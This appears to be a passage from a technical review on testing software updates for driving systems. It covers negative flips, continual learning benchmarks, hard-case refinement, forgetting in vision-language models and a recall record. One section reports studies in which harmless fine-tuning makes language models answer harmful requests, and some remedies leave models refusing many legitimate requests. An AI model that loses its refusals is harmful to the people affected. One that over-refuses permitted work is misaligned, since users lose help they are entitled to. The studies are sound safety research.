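If 300 cases show no new failures, the true rate of new failures could still be as high as 1%. If the cars in service meet 10,000 pedestrians at night each day, that rate would mean up to 100 new misses a day. Lowering this upper bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases with no new failures. A single new failure raises the bound to about 4.7 divided by the number of cases, or 1.6% for 300 cases.

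If there are no new failures in 100 cases, the upper bound on the rate of new failures is 3%. This is tighter than the sampling margin given earlier, which was 12 percentage points for the roughly 100 night images in the ACDC validation set.

The rule requires independent cases drawn at random from the conditions the claim is about. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 300 frames from ten drives may provide little more information than ten independent cases, and ten cases without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to 26%. A collection of past accidents and known failures isn't a random sample either. Passing it usefully shows that the new version still handles those cases, but it doesn't bound the failure rate on others.

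The meaning of the bound also depends on which images are in the test. If they are a random sample of all images, the bound limits the negative flip rate as defined above. If the developer keeps only images that the old detector got right, it limits the share of those that the new detector gets wrong. In the worked example, these figures are 3% and 3.3%.

### Reusing the same test set

A test that allows no new failures is hard to pass. If ordinary retraining causes new errors on 6 of every 1,000 images, a new version will pass a test of 300 random images only about one time in six. A developer might then retrain from different random starting weights until one version passes.

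Testing several candidates until one passes undermines the 95% confidence. If every candidate has a true flip rate of 1%, each has about a 5% chance of showing no flips in 300 cases. With 20 candidates that make unrelated errors, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The developer can correct for this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and dividing the allowed 5% by that number. For 20 attempts, the upper bound on the flip rate becomes about 6/n, which is 2% for 300 cases. Lowering it to 1% takes about 600 cases without a flip.

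That correction is no longer enough once the developer uses the failed images to improve the next version. If they add similar images to the training data, the detector may learn those scenes without getting better at others. At the extreme, a detector trained on the 300 test images could pass the test every time and still miss people in other images.

Comparing each new model only with the one it replaces can also hide losses over a long series of updates. Once a developer accepts an update that loses a case, the version in service gets that case wrong, so the case can't count as a negative flip in the next comparison. Ten updates that each lose up to 1% of cases could together lose up to 10%, even if each passed a clean test. Checking each update against a record of every case that any released version got right would reveal the accumulated loss, at least among the recorded cases.

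A developer therefore needs a permanent collection of known cases and, for each release, a fresh random sample not used in training. Labelling the fresh sample is expensive when the important cases are rare. If 1 image in 100 shows a pedestrian at night, as in the worked example, the developer has to label about 30,000 random images to find 300 of them.

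## Driving simulation: updated planners and systems that retrain on their hard cases

ContinualDrive is a benchmark for updates to planners, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path. The planners receive the positions of nearby road users, a map and the route from recordings of real drives, so the benchmark does not test for perception errors such as missed pedestrians. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Drive*, let each updated planner drive in simulation and count the scenarios that the deployed planner passed and the new one fails. Each of these is a negative flip for a whole stretch of driving instead of a single image.

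### How ContinualDrive works

The recordings come from nuPlan, a large collection of real drives with its own simulator. Li and colleagues sorted 413,939 training samples into seven groups and updated each planner on one group after another. The groups are named after junctions, following another vehicle, hard cornering, driving near several vehicles, waiting for pedestrians, pick-up and drop-off areas, and standing in traffic. However, in five of the groups, fewer than 5% of the training samples show the named situation, and the training samples in the pick-up group all come from car parks. An eighth group, high-speed driving, is used only in the tests.

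The benchmark uses two planners. PlanTF has 2 million weights, and its deployed version is one that Li and colleagues trained themselves on junctions, standing traffic and high-speed driving. Diffusion Planner has 6 million weights, and they used its official release. They updated each planner in four ways:

- Full fine-tuning changes all the weights.
- Adapters are small trainable modules added to a frozen network. They amount to 1.6% of PlanTF's weights and 0.6% of Diffusion Planner's.
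- Replay trains the same adapters and also stores 512 samples from every completed group.
- Gradient projection trains the adapters but removes the part of each gradient that would disturb earlier groups.

None of the methods stores any data from the deployed planner's original training.

In the main test, each planner drove 56 twenty-second scenarios, eight from each group. The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety, progress and comfort. A planner passes a scenario if it causes no collision, stays within the drivable area, travels in the correct direction and makes at least a fifth of the expected progress. Other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. In a second version of the test, the other vehicles respond to the car by following a simple rule for keeping their distance.

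Li and colleagues compare every result with the deployed planner, which an update would replace. Continual learning studies more often compare a model's final performance on a group with its performance just after learning that group. This comparison can miss a drop in performance.

### What backward transfer misses

Let Q(i, j) be the planner's score, after i updates, on the group it learns in update j. Q(0, j) is then the deployed planner's score on that group. Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change on the first six groups between learning them and the end of the sequence:

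BWT = (1/6) Σ [Q(7, j) − Q(j, j)], for j = 1 to 6

The seventh group is left out because no update follows it. The change from the deployed planner to the point at which each group has just been learned is

Δ_end = (1/7) Σ [Q(j, j) − Q(0, j)], for j = 1 to 7

Adding the two gives the total change from the deployed planner to the final one:

Δ_fin = Δ_end + (6/7) BWT

Suppose the deployed planner scores 0.60 on waiting for pedestrians. Updates on other groups lower the score to 0.40, training on the group itself raises it to 0.45, and later updates don't change it. Backward transfer for the group is zero because it only counts changes after the planner trained on that group, even though the score is 0.15 lower than at deployment.

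Similarly, in all 24 main runs of the experiments, earlier updates lowered the average closed-loop score on groups the planner had not yet reached, and learning those groups mostly failed to restore it. Over the 12 PlanTF runs, the average Δ_end was −0.130 and backward transfer was −0.007, for a total loss of 0.135, so a developer who looked only at backward transfer would conclude that PlanTF had forgotten almost nothing.

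Many individual results also changed, even though the average change was near zero. Across those 12 runs, after the planner had learned the old groups, 116 of their passes became failures and 117 failures became passes. Some of these changes come from ordinary variation between training runs rather than the choice of training data, since two runs of the same method with different random seeds disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. The image classifiers that Yan and colleagues retrained showed the same kind of variation.

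### Results against the deployed planner

The table shows the results after all seven updates. The deployed PlanTF passed 32 of the 56 scenarios and the deployed Diffusion Planner passed 48. Open-loop error is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took.

| Planner and method | Closed-loop score | Passes lost | Passes gained | Open-loop error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
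| PlanTF, deployed | 0.528 | – | – | 3.6 m |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 19 | 4 | 5.5 m |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 12 | 4 | 4.8 m |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 9 | 5 | 3.0 m |
| Adapters with projection | 0.406 | 9 | 3 | 4.2 m |
| Diffusion Planner, deployed | 0.823 | – | – | 3.0 m |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.538 | 14 | 3 | 8.4 m |
| Adapters | 0.318 | 28 | 2 | 11.2 m |
| Adapters with replay | 0.828 | 1 | 2 | 3.8 m |
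| Adapters with projection | 0.832 | 1 | 3 | 3.9 m |

Diffusion Planner did worse with adapters alone than with full fine-tuning, even though the adapters left more than 99% of its weights frozen. Replay and projection kept its score slightly above the deployed planner's, but the differences are too small to count as improvements. Replay lowered the score on 32 scenarios and raised it on only 7, mostly by small amounts.

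Li and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for the final change in score and pass rate in all 24 runs, in both versions of the simulation. None of the 96 intervals lay entirely above zero, so no core method measurably improved on the deployed planner. But the test had only 56 scenarios, 8 per group, and could easily miss a modest improvement. Detecting a gain of 0.05 reliably would take about 90 scenarios per group for PlanTF and 63 for Diffusion Planner.

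Li and colleagues also ran eight updated planners on a larger test with 90 scenarios per group, and all eight scored below their deployed versions. This makes it less likely that the smaller test missed an improvement. Diffusion Planner scored 0.820 with replay and 0.829 with projection, compared with 0.851 before the updates. The scores have no uncertainty intervals, so they do not establish that the small losses are real either.

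No update rehearsed the high-speed group, and Diffusion Planner's open-loop error on it rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres with replay, although the planner forgot little on the groups in the sequence. More than half of the increase had appeared by the end of the first update. Some of that early increase may have come from a change of weights, because the official release uses a running average of the weights over training, whereas the updated planners used the latest weights.

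### Why open-loop error can point the other way

The updated planner had lower closed-loop scores and pass rates than the deployed planner in all 12 PlanTF runs, but in six of them its open-loop error was also lower. A developer who released every update that reduced open-loop error would have released those six planners, even though they drove worse. Replay is the clearest case in the table. Its open-loop error fell by half a metre, but the planner lost nine passes and gained five.

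An open-loop test starts each prediction from the position the human driver had reached, so the planner's mistakes never affect its later predictions. In closed loop, a small steering error puts the car in a slightly unusual position, where the next plan may be worse. Average distance from the human's path also ignores obstacles. A path one metre to the left of the human's may be harmless on an empty road but cause a crash beside a parked lorry.

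In individual scenarios, open-loop error is only weakly connected to whether the planner passes. Among the scenarios that PlanTF had passed before the updates, the final planner failed 34% of those where its open-loop error had improved and 42% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. In one run with adapters, PlanTF's last update also increased the open-loop error on the other groups by 1.56 metres, but the planner passed 13 more of their scenarios and failed none that it had passed before the update.

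Open-loop error was still useful for detecting severe damage. It rose to more than 8 metres in each of the four runs in which Diffusion Planner collapsed. Since the test needs no simulation, a developer could use it to reject the worst updates before using closed-loop tests to choose among the rest.

### What the order of updates changed

Most of the damage to Diffusion Planner's adapters came from one update, on the group named after standing in traffic. When this update came last, it increased the average open-loop error on the other six groups by about 8 metres. It did similar damage when it came first or fourth, but the next update largely undid that damage. With the order reversed, the adapters ended with a closed-loop score of 0.776 instead of 0.318.

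The measured benefit of replay therefore depended on the order of the updates. Replay finished 0.510 ahead of plain adapters in the original order and 0.460 ahead with a second random seed, but only 0.011 ahead in reverse. When the harmful update came fourth, the final difference was 0.046, but this hides a poor intermediate version that a developer releasing every version would have put on the road. At its worst stage, the planner with plain adapters had an open-loop error of 12.6 metres, compared with 4.1 for replay.

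Replay and projection prevented this collapse except when the harmful group came first. Neither method has anything stored before the first update, so protecting the planner from the start would require samples from the deployed planner's training data.

It is unclear why updating on this group does so much damage. Only 4% of its training samples carry the standing-in-traffic label, so the group's name explains little. Size is only part of the reason, because when Li and colleagues cut every group to 10,000 samples, updating on this one still added 3.9 metres to the error on the other groups, far more than any other update did. The collapse might also depend on training without the running average of weights, but they did not test this.

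### What joint training leaves unexplained

If forgetting between groups caused the whole loss, training on all the groups at once should remove it. Li and colleagues shuffled the seven groups together and trained each deployed planner on the mixture, using the same number of samples as in the sequential runs. PlanTF with full fine-tuning scored 0.480 on the mixture, compared with 0.258 after sequential updates, and Diffusion Planner with adapters scored 0.822, up from 0.318.

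Joint training therefore recovered 0.222 of the 0.270 that PlanTF had lost and nearly all of Diffusion Planner's loss. PlanTF's remaining loss of 0.048 is too small to confirm with the 56 scenarios, though joint training could still have erased something from the planner's original training. More importantly, neither planner scored higher than its deployed version, despite more than 400,000 additional samples. Forgetting between groups can't explain this, because each planner trained on all the groups at once.

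The training objective may explain the worse closed-loop results. Both planners learn to reproduce what human drivers did, and joint training made PlanTF better at that. Its open-loop error fell from 3.6 metres to 3.2 with full fine-tuning and 2.9 with adapters, while every closed-loop measure got worse. PlanTF's first update is also consistent with this explanation. It used junction scenes, which were already part of the planner's original training, yet it accounted for 44% to 93% (depending on the method) of the loss in closed-loop performance measured just after each group was learned. With full fine-tuning, shifted normalisation statistics may also have contributed, as they did in Kalb's perception models.

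Replay may therefore preserve a planner's abilities without making the update worthwhile. If more recordings of good driving don't help, the planner may need to train on the situations it handles badly. Several newer systems use failures to change the driving model itself, unlike the monitors described earlier, which learned from failures but left the driving model unchanged.

### R2SE: adapters for the hardest cases

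R2SE is a method for refining end-to-end systems, which go from camera images to a planned path and are trained as a whole. It therefore includes perception, unlike ContinualDrive. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, first run the trained system on its own training data and give each case a difficulty score:

difficulty = (1 − driving score) + 0.1 × perception error + 0.01 × planning uncertainty

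The driving score falls to zero if the planned path leads to a serious collision or leaves the drivable area. Because this score dominates the formula R2SE uses to find hard cases, R2SE can find cases where the system is confident but wrong, which a search for uncertain predictions would miss.

R2SE selects the hardest 1% of cases, freezes the original network, and trains six sets of adapters on these cases by reinforcement learning, which tries out several paths and makes the ones with high driving scores more likely. The training also includes randomly chosen ordinary cases and continues to reward paths like the human driver's. Choosing more hard cases did not help, as the average driving score on the test set was 91.6 out of 100 with the hardest 1% and 90.9 with the hardest 10%.

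During use, the system decides for each input whether to apply the adapters. It measures how much the six sets disagree and compares this with their disagreement on the hard training cases. Because the original weights never change, the system can return to its earlier behaviour at any time. ContinualDrive also froze the rest of the network, but its adapters were always active, so it could not do this. The average driving score was 87.0 for the original system, 89.7 with the adapters always on and 91.6 when the system decided for each input.

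Liu and colleagues describe the switch in two contradictory ways. In one passage, they write that the system returns to the original network when the adapters are unusually uncertain, but their formula applies the adapters in exactly those cases. The results fit the formula. At the lowest threshold tested, either the original network or the adapters handled only 2.09% of cases, and the average score was 90.1. If the adapters had handled that share, they could have raised the original network's score of 87.0 by at most 2.09 points, to 89.1. The original network must therefore have handled the 2.09% and the adapters the rest.

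The direction matters because the adapters can also disagree when an input is unlike anything they have learned. They might disagree as much on a snow scene as on a known hard case, and the system would then rely on adapters that had never been trained on snow.

### What the 41% reduction in forgetting means

Liu and colleagues report that R2SE reduced case forgetting by 41% compared with fine-tuning the system with reinforcement learning and no adapters. They count a case as forgotten if its driving score is lower after the refinement than before. If fine-tuning without adapters made 40% of cases worse, for example, R2SE would still make 23.6% worse.

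The figure therefore shows that R2SE forgets less than a method that, according to the same paper, forgets severely. The 41% reduction is relative to that method, not to the deployed system, where by definition no cases had got worse. The measure also treats a tiny drop in comfort and a new collision as the same kind of loss. To decide whether to release an update, a developer would need to know how many previously safe cases are no longer safe.

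The forgetting result comes from 12,146 nuPlan cases in non-reactive simulation. The system plans one four-second path from recorded sensor data, and the simulator scores that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The system never sees new images resulting from its own driving, so the test falls between open-loop and closed-loop. The test also uses the driving score that the adapters were trained to increase, which may favour R2SE.

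Liu and colleagues also tested R2SE in full closed loop, on 220 difficult scenarios in the CARLA simulator. The success rate rose from 67.3% to 69.5%, a gain of about five scenarios. Success in emergency braking rose from 83.3% to 90.0%, but success in merging fell from 58.8% to 53.3%. With so few scenarios, both changes could be due to chance.

### Corrections from a planner's own mistakes

R2SE searches existing recordings for hard cases. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, instead let the current planner drive in simulation, and they collect the situations its driving leads to. Their planner, like those in ContinualDrive, receives object positions rather than images. It chooses among 4,096 possible four-second paths.

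The rollout-retrieval method looks for failures (collisions and departures from the road), risks (less than a second to a possible collision) and conflicts (driving that differs markedly from the human's, such as moving off when the human waited). A crash may become unavoidable before it happens, so the method goes back over the preceding four seconds. At each moment, it checks whether any of the possible paths would still have been safe and legal. It uses the best of these as training targets and discards moments that have none.

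The human driver's path is a reliable guide only while the simulated car is close to where the human was. There, similarity to the human path makes up 80% of a target's score. Once the car has strayed far away, that similarity no longer counts, and the score depends on safety, progress, comfort and how well the target follows the route.

After each round, the planner trains on the new corrections, up to 4,096 stored ones from earlier rounds, and a smaller share of ordinary human driving. The stored corrections are balanced across types of scenario and types of mistake. For these stored cases, the method also uses distillation to preserve the planner's earlier ranking of the paths.

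The next table shows how the nuPlan score, here out of 100, changed over five rounds on 272 difficult scenarios.

| Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving in the same scenarios | 60.7 | 60.8 | – | – | – | – |
| New corrections only | 60.7 | 71.3 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 79.5 | 76.2 |
| Full method, with stored corrections | 60.7 | 71.6 | 78.6 | 80.7 | 83.0 | 83.5 |

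Training on human driving brought almost no improvement, which fits the joint-training result in ContinualDrive. The corrections produced most of the first-round gain, even without replay. Replay and distillation mattered more in later rounds, and without them the score fell by more than three points in the last round.

The total score again combines gains on some measures with losses on others. After the first round, the planner collided less, raising its collision score from 75.6 to 91.4, but it became overcautious and its progress score fell from 94.8 to 74.7. Later rounds restored most of the lost progress. Between the third and fifth rounds, the total rose by almost three points while the collision score fell from 94.9 to 93.2, a drop equivalent to four or five of the 272 scenarios.

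A more serious limitation is that Gong and colleagues collected the mistakes, trained the planner and measured the final scores on the same scenarios. The results show that a planner can learn to avoid mistakes it has already made and retain the corrections over several rounds, but not how it would drive in new scenarios. In simulations where other vehicles responded to the car, the score also rose, from 65.3 to 78.4, without further training. This makes it less likely that the planner merely memorised the other vehicles' movements, but the roads and starting positions were the same.

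An update to the driving system can invalidate collision labels like those used to train the monitor for Apollo. These stored corrections stay valid because each describes a good path from a particular position, whichever version of the system reaches it. But an updated planner may rarely get into the old situations, so the developer still has to run it to find new mistakes.

### Learning from a stream of unlabelled video

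The two methods above work only where something scores the driving. *Uncertainty-Guided Never-Ending Learning to Drive* (Lai, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2024) trains a camera-based system on ordinary driving videos with no record of speed or steering, including millions of frames from the web. Five teacher models estimate how the car moved from one frame to the next. The average of their estimates gives the path that the driving model should learn, and the spread measures uncertainty.

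The system treats frames with high uncertainty as the most informative and stores them for replay. These frames are also the most likely to have wrong labels, so the system replaces an uncertain path with an average of the paths estimated just before and after it. It then discards samples that still look too noisy. This precaution matters because mislabelled images did more harm than good in Kalb's replay test.

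Apart from the stored frames, the model sees each collection of video only once. After n collections, it minimises

L = (1/n) L_new + (1 − 1/n) L_stored

The first collection therefore gets all the weight, but by the tenth, new video gets 10% and stored frames get 90%. This protects old knowledge better with each collection but slows adaptation. If snow first appeared in the hundredth collection, it would initially get a weight of only 1%, and most of what the model learned about it would depend on which snow frames were stored in memory.

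The teachers' uncertainty indicates how hard a frame is to label, not how hard it is to drive. Suppose a human driver brakes for a pedestrian on an unlit road. All five teachers may agree that the car slowed down, so the frame has low uncertainty and may never enter the memory, even if the driving model would have hit the pedestrian. The system never uses the driving model's own failures to decide which frames to keep.

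According to Li and colleagues, the main tests of how well this system retains its abilities are open loop. The supplement includes a closed-loop test in CARLA, but it uses a separately trained model. Because worse versions of PlanTF often passed on open-loop error, good retention in the main tests is weak evidence that the system would keep driving safely after each update.

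## Fine-tuning tests on large pretrained models

Some newer driving systems are built on a vision-language model, a large network already trained on a wide range of images and text. Such a model may recognise geese or police officers on a road, even though they rarely appear in driving footage, because it learned about them from its earlier training data. Developers then train the model further on driving data (fine-tuning), which can erase the knowledge they chose it for.

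In the snow example, the developer had trained the detector on clear nights and might still have the footage. A developer who starts from someone else's pretrained model often has its weights but not its training data. Without that data, they can't retrain from scratch, replay the original examples or use them to calculate which weights matter most. They also have no list of what the model knew, so they have to guess what to test.

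When the earlier data are available, replay still works well. Lin, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-Assisted Continual learning for Visual Question Answering in Self-Driving*, trained a model on four kinds of driving question, one after another. They scored its answers by BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. The model scored 25.8 without protection against forgetting, 39.7 with EWC and 55.8 with replay. Adding distillation and a penalty on feature changes to replay gave 55.3, so on this measure the whole gain came from replay. Joint training normally sets the upper limit but scored only 49.6, so that baseline may have been weak. The test covers only what the model learned from the researchers' driving data, not what it knew from pretraining.

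### Rare objects as a test of pretrained knowledge

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, measured the loss of pretrained knowledge using rare objects. They collected about 200,000 driving scenes from 15 sources and gave each element of a scene a rarity score:

r(e) = log((N + α) / (n_e + α))

Here N is the number of images, n_e is the number that contain element e, and α is a constant that keeps the score finite. With 200,000 images, and ignoring α, an element found in 20 of them scores 9.2 and one found in half of them scores 0.7. An image's score is the sum of its elements' scores, adjusted so that an image doesn't count as rare just because it contains many common objects.

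Human reviewers kept 1,000 of the roughly 2,500 highest-scoring images as the test for forgetting. After cleaning, the remaining collection became a training set of 180,000 scenes with 900,000 questions and answers.

In the test, a model names the noteworthy objects in each image without hints. A language model judge scores each labelled object 1 if the answer shows that the tested model perceived it clearly, 0.5 if vaguely and 0 if not at all. The average score is the model's recall, and the knowledge retention rate is its recall after fine-tuning divided by its recall before.

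The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights. The last two rows are for versions of the remedy Mao and colleagues propose.

| Training | Recall of rare objects | Retention | Score on traffic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.8 | – | 28.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 23.6 | 64.3% | 35.4 |
| LoRA | 23.8 | 64.6% | 22.3 |
| Driving experts | 27.4 | 74.4% | 35.0 |
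| Driving experts and learned prompts | 29.0 | 79.0% | 41.0 |

Full fine-tuning improved the model's answers to traffic questions but reduced its recall by more than a third, a loss that a developer who checked only the traffic questions would have missed. LoRA, which trains small added matrices, made both scores worse. Across six base models, retention with LoRA ranged from 43% to 71%. Nine published driving models retained between 30% and 74%. One of them, RecogDrive, overlooked kerbs and rocks that its base model had recognised, and planned unsafe paths as a result.

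Retention compares two averages, so newly recognised objects can hide lost ones. The test also depends on what a model mentions, so fine-tuning on short driving answers could lower recall even if the model would still recognise the object when asked about it directly. The choice of judge seems to matter less, since judges from three companies ranked the models almost identically.

### Routing between driving experts

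The remedy, called the Drive Expert Adapter, freezes the pretrained model and adds two trainable parts. The first is a collection of learned prompts, which are lists of numbers placed before the question. The system selects the prompts that best match the question's meaning. The second is a set of LoRA modules called experts, each intended for a kind of scene, such as a dense junction or bad weather. A small network uses the prompt and cues such as visibility and traffic density to choose the most relevant experts and combine their outputs.

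Most of the improvement over ordinary LoRA comes from the experts, which are themselves LoRA modules. The experts raised retention by about 10 points, and the prompts added about 5. Mao and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as moving the adaptation from weights to prompts.

The system still lost a fifth of the original recall because the added parts change its answers, even though the pretrained weights stay the same. It might recover more of that recall if the small network could also choose to use no expert, so that the original model handled scenes that none of the experts suits. R2SE, the driving system, does something similar by applying its adapters only to some inputs.

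Mao and colleagues also argue that varied training data reduce forgetting, but their results are mixed. With the experts and prompts, the model retained 79.0% after training on their data and 76.0% after training on ImpromptuVLA, a smaller collection from eight sources. With full fine-tuning, it retained less after training on their data (64.3%) than after training on ImpromptuVLA (68.4%).

### Adding abstention without losing correct answers

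A model that no longer recognises an object is less dangerous if it abstains instead of guessing. But teaching it to abstain requires another update, which can make it lose correct answers. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, proposes ReFrain, a method that limits this loss.

The tests use multiple-choice questions about images, always with "none of the above" as an option. For answerable questions, another option is correct. For unanswerable ones, "none of the above" is correct because the right option is missing, the options don't fit the question, or the image doesn't fit the question.

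The aim is to abstain on as many unanswerable questions as possible while keeping L, the negative flip rate on the answerable ones, at or below a budget ε.

ReFrain does not change the model's weights. It calculates a score s(x) from the numbers the model produces when choosing the first token of its answer, so scoring doesn't require running the model again. Zhang trains this calculation on answerable and unanswerable questions, so that a low score indicates an unanswerable one. If the score is below a threshold τ, ReFrain replaces the answer with "none of the above". Otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged, so it cannot correct the model's mistakes on answerable questions.

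To set the threshold, Zhang runs the model on separate calibration questions and chooses the highest τ that keeps L within the budget. Suppose the model answers four calibration questions correctly, with scores of 2, 3, 5 and 8. If it may lose none of them, the highest τ is 2, because the system replaces only answers that score below the threshold. Allowing one loss raises τ to 3. The real calibration set has 2,406 answerable questions, so a budget of 0.5% allows 12 losses. Changing the budget requires a new threshold but no retraining.

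Zhang tested ReFrain on a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable questions. EmbLoRA, an alternative in the table, retrains the model with an extra signal about how well the image and text match.

| Method | Correct abstentions | Correct answers lost | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model alone | 54.6% | – | – |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
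| ReFrain, 0.5% budget | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| ReFrain's score with its default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
| EmbLoRA | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Training the model to abstain | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

EmbLoRA lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.37 points, even though the model lost 62 answers it had previously got right. Training the model to abstain especially harmed what it had learned most recently. The model lost 34 of the 57 answers that the earlier fine-tuning had corrected, or 60%, compared with about 2% of its other correct answers. The 57 answers come from only 28 groups of related images, so the exact share is uncertain.

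The budget limits losses on the calibration questions but doesn't guarantee the same limit on other questions. With a budget of 1%, ReFrain abstained correctly on 82.9% of unanswerable questions but lost 70 correct answers, or 1.24%. A budget of zero does give a limited guarantee. The calibration questions form 183 groups of related images, and a new group can lose a correct answer only if one of its correct answers scores lower than every correct answer in those 183 groups. If the new group comes from the same source, so that each of the 184 groups is equally likely to contain the lowest score, the chance that it loses any correct answers is at most 1/184, or 0.54%.

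Zhang then froze the models and thresholds and tested them on 228 new questions about science diagrams, each with its options in several orders. With the 0.5% budget, ReFrain raised correct abstentions from 21.7% to 66.1% and lost no correct answers. Training the model to abstain did slightly better on these questions. It reached 71.0% correct abstentions, lost four correct answers and corrected five errors. ReFrain's advantage therefore depends on the questions and on how much losing a correct answer matters.

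Fine-tuning also made abstention harder. With no losses allowed, ReFrain's rate of correct abstentions was 67.9% on the original model and 61.9% on the fine-tuned one. Zhang trained the score and chose the threshold separately for each model, so an outdated monitor can't explain the drop. One correct answer with an unusually low score could lower the zero-loss threshold, but the rate also fell with a 0.5% loss budget, from 80.6% to 74.1%. The experiment used one training run, so the size of the effect may vary.

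In a car, ReFrain's budget would limit false alarms in which the system rejects a correct prediction, but it would not limit missed failures. With the 0.5% budget, the system still answered about a quarter of the unanswerable questions. The method also gets no credit for abstaining when a question is answerable but the model's answer is wrong. A missed pedestrian is that kind of failure, so a version for driving would need to maximise alarms on wrong predictions instead.

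### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and several studies have tested whether the models still refuse after further training on harmless data. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) first trained LLaMA2-7B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests paired with answers. They then fine-tuned separate copies on mathematics problems, film reviews and programming tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning, the mathematics copy answered 66.0% of harmful test requests, the film-review copy 6.2% and the programming copy 46.4%.

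Several continual learning methods prevented most of this. One stores 250 to 500 of the original safety examples and trains the model to reproduce its earlier outputs on them. It kept harmful answers below 1% after all three tasks, while the score on mathematics fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. Distillation on the new task's data, with no stored safety examples, kept harmful answers at or below 4.3%. With EWC, however, the model still answered 44.8% of harmful requests after the mathematics training, and its programming score fell from 20.7% to 8.5%.

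*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning itself can weaken safety training, whatever the data contain. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report further evidence. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German news summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. In every order, both models answered more of 240 harmful requests after training than before. The average share answered rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

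The order of tasks mattered here, as it did for the planners in ContinualDrive. Llama's rate rose only to 10.4% after science questions when they came first, but finished at 47.7% on average when they came last. The effect doesn't require varied tasks, since training on three batches of code raised Mistral's rate by 17.5 points and Llama's by 22.9.

To compare remedies, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 stored examples into the 5,000 for each task. Of the stored examples, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with answers. Replay trained the model on the stored responses, while distillation trained it to match the original model's outputs on the same examples. The table gives averages over three task orders. The harmless requests are difficult ones that resemble harmful requests.

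| Training | Mistral: harmful answered | Mistral: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answered | Llama: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made both models refuse fewer requests, harmful and harmless alike, much as a monitor with a higher alarm threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more failures. Replay had the opposite effect, most clearly on Mistral. These refusal rates don't show whether the models also became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

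Distillation kept both models close to their original behaviour, including its faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the difficult harmless ones. Kalb's segmentation networks also learned the old model's mistakes through distillation. Even perfectly preserving a deployed detector's behaviour is not enough if it already misses too many pedestrians at night.

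The downside of replay hardly showed in scores on the three tasks. Mistral's code score, for example, stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method. The downside did depend on the mix of stored examples. In two task orders, when the combined method used equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, Mistral's refusal rate on harmless requests fell by 11 to 15 points, but the rate at which it answered harmful ones rose by 1 to 6 points.

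Automated judges scored all these responses, and the models are small by current standards. Harmful answers rose less in Gemma-2-9B, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested, going from 2.1% to 8.5% on average over the six orders. The effect could differ again in much larger models.

### From refusals to perception alarms

A few hundred stored examples can protect refusals because developers know which behaviour they want to keep and can write examples of it. They can't write examples of everything a vision-language model learned in pretraining. Distillation without stored examples looks more useful for preserving that knowledge, since developers still have the original model to copy. But it works only if the original model's outputs on the new data reflect the knowledge at risk. Distilling on driving footage without geese, for example, is unlikely to preserve what the model learned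 about geese. Distilling from the original model's answers on a broad collection of public images might help, though it would also copy that model's errors.

Stored refusals also stay correct from one version to the next, because any model should refuse a harmful request. The same is true of Zhang's unanswerable questions. Stored perception alarms don't stay correct, because they depend on the current model's errors, so the developer has to relabel them after each update before replaying them.

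## Records from deployed systems and the rules for updating them

Some updates to driving software have made cars behave worse on public roads. In the United States, most of the public evidence is in recall reports, which manufacturers must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, when they find a safety defect. The manufacturer writes the report's account of the defect and its cause.

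### Tesla's recall of October 2021

Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla sent FSD Beta 10.3 to owners testing its Full Self-Driving (FSD) driver-assistance system. By the next morning, some had reported false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. Tesla recalled 11,728 cars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). The company had received 39 customer reports that might be related and knew of no crashes or injuries.

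The update had broken communication between two computer chips. The fault appeared when a car woke from a power-saving mode in which one chip sleeps. The neural networks that process video on that chip then ran less consistently than expected and could produce negative velocities for other vehicles, which set off the warnings and the brakes.

Tesla attributed the fault to the connection between the chips, not to the networks' training, so this was not forgetting. A driver could not have told the difference, because a network that had forgotten how to judge speed might cause the same false braking. Running stored images through the old and new networks would probably have missed the fault, which occurred only when a car had just left sleep mode. Developers therefore also have to test updates on the car's own hardware, in each operating mode.

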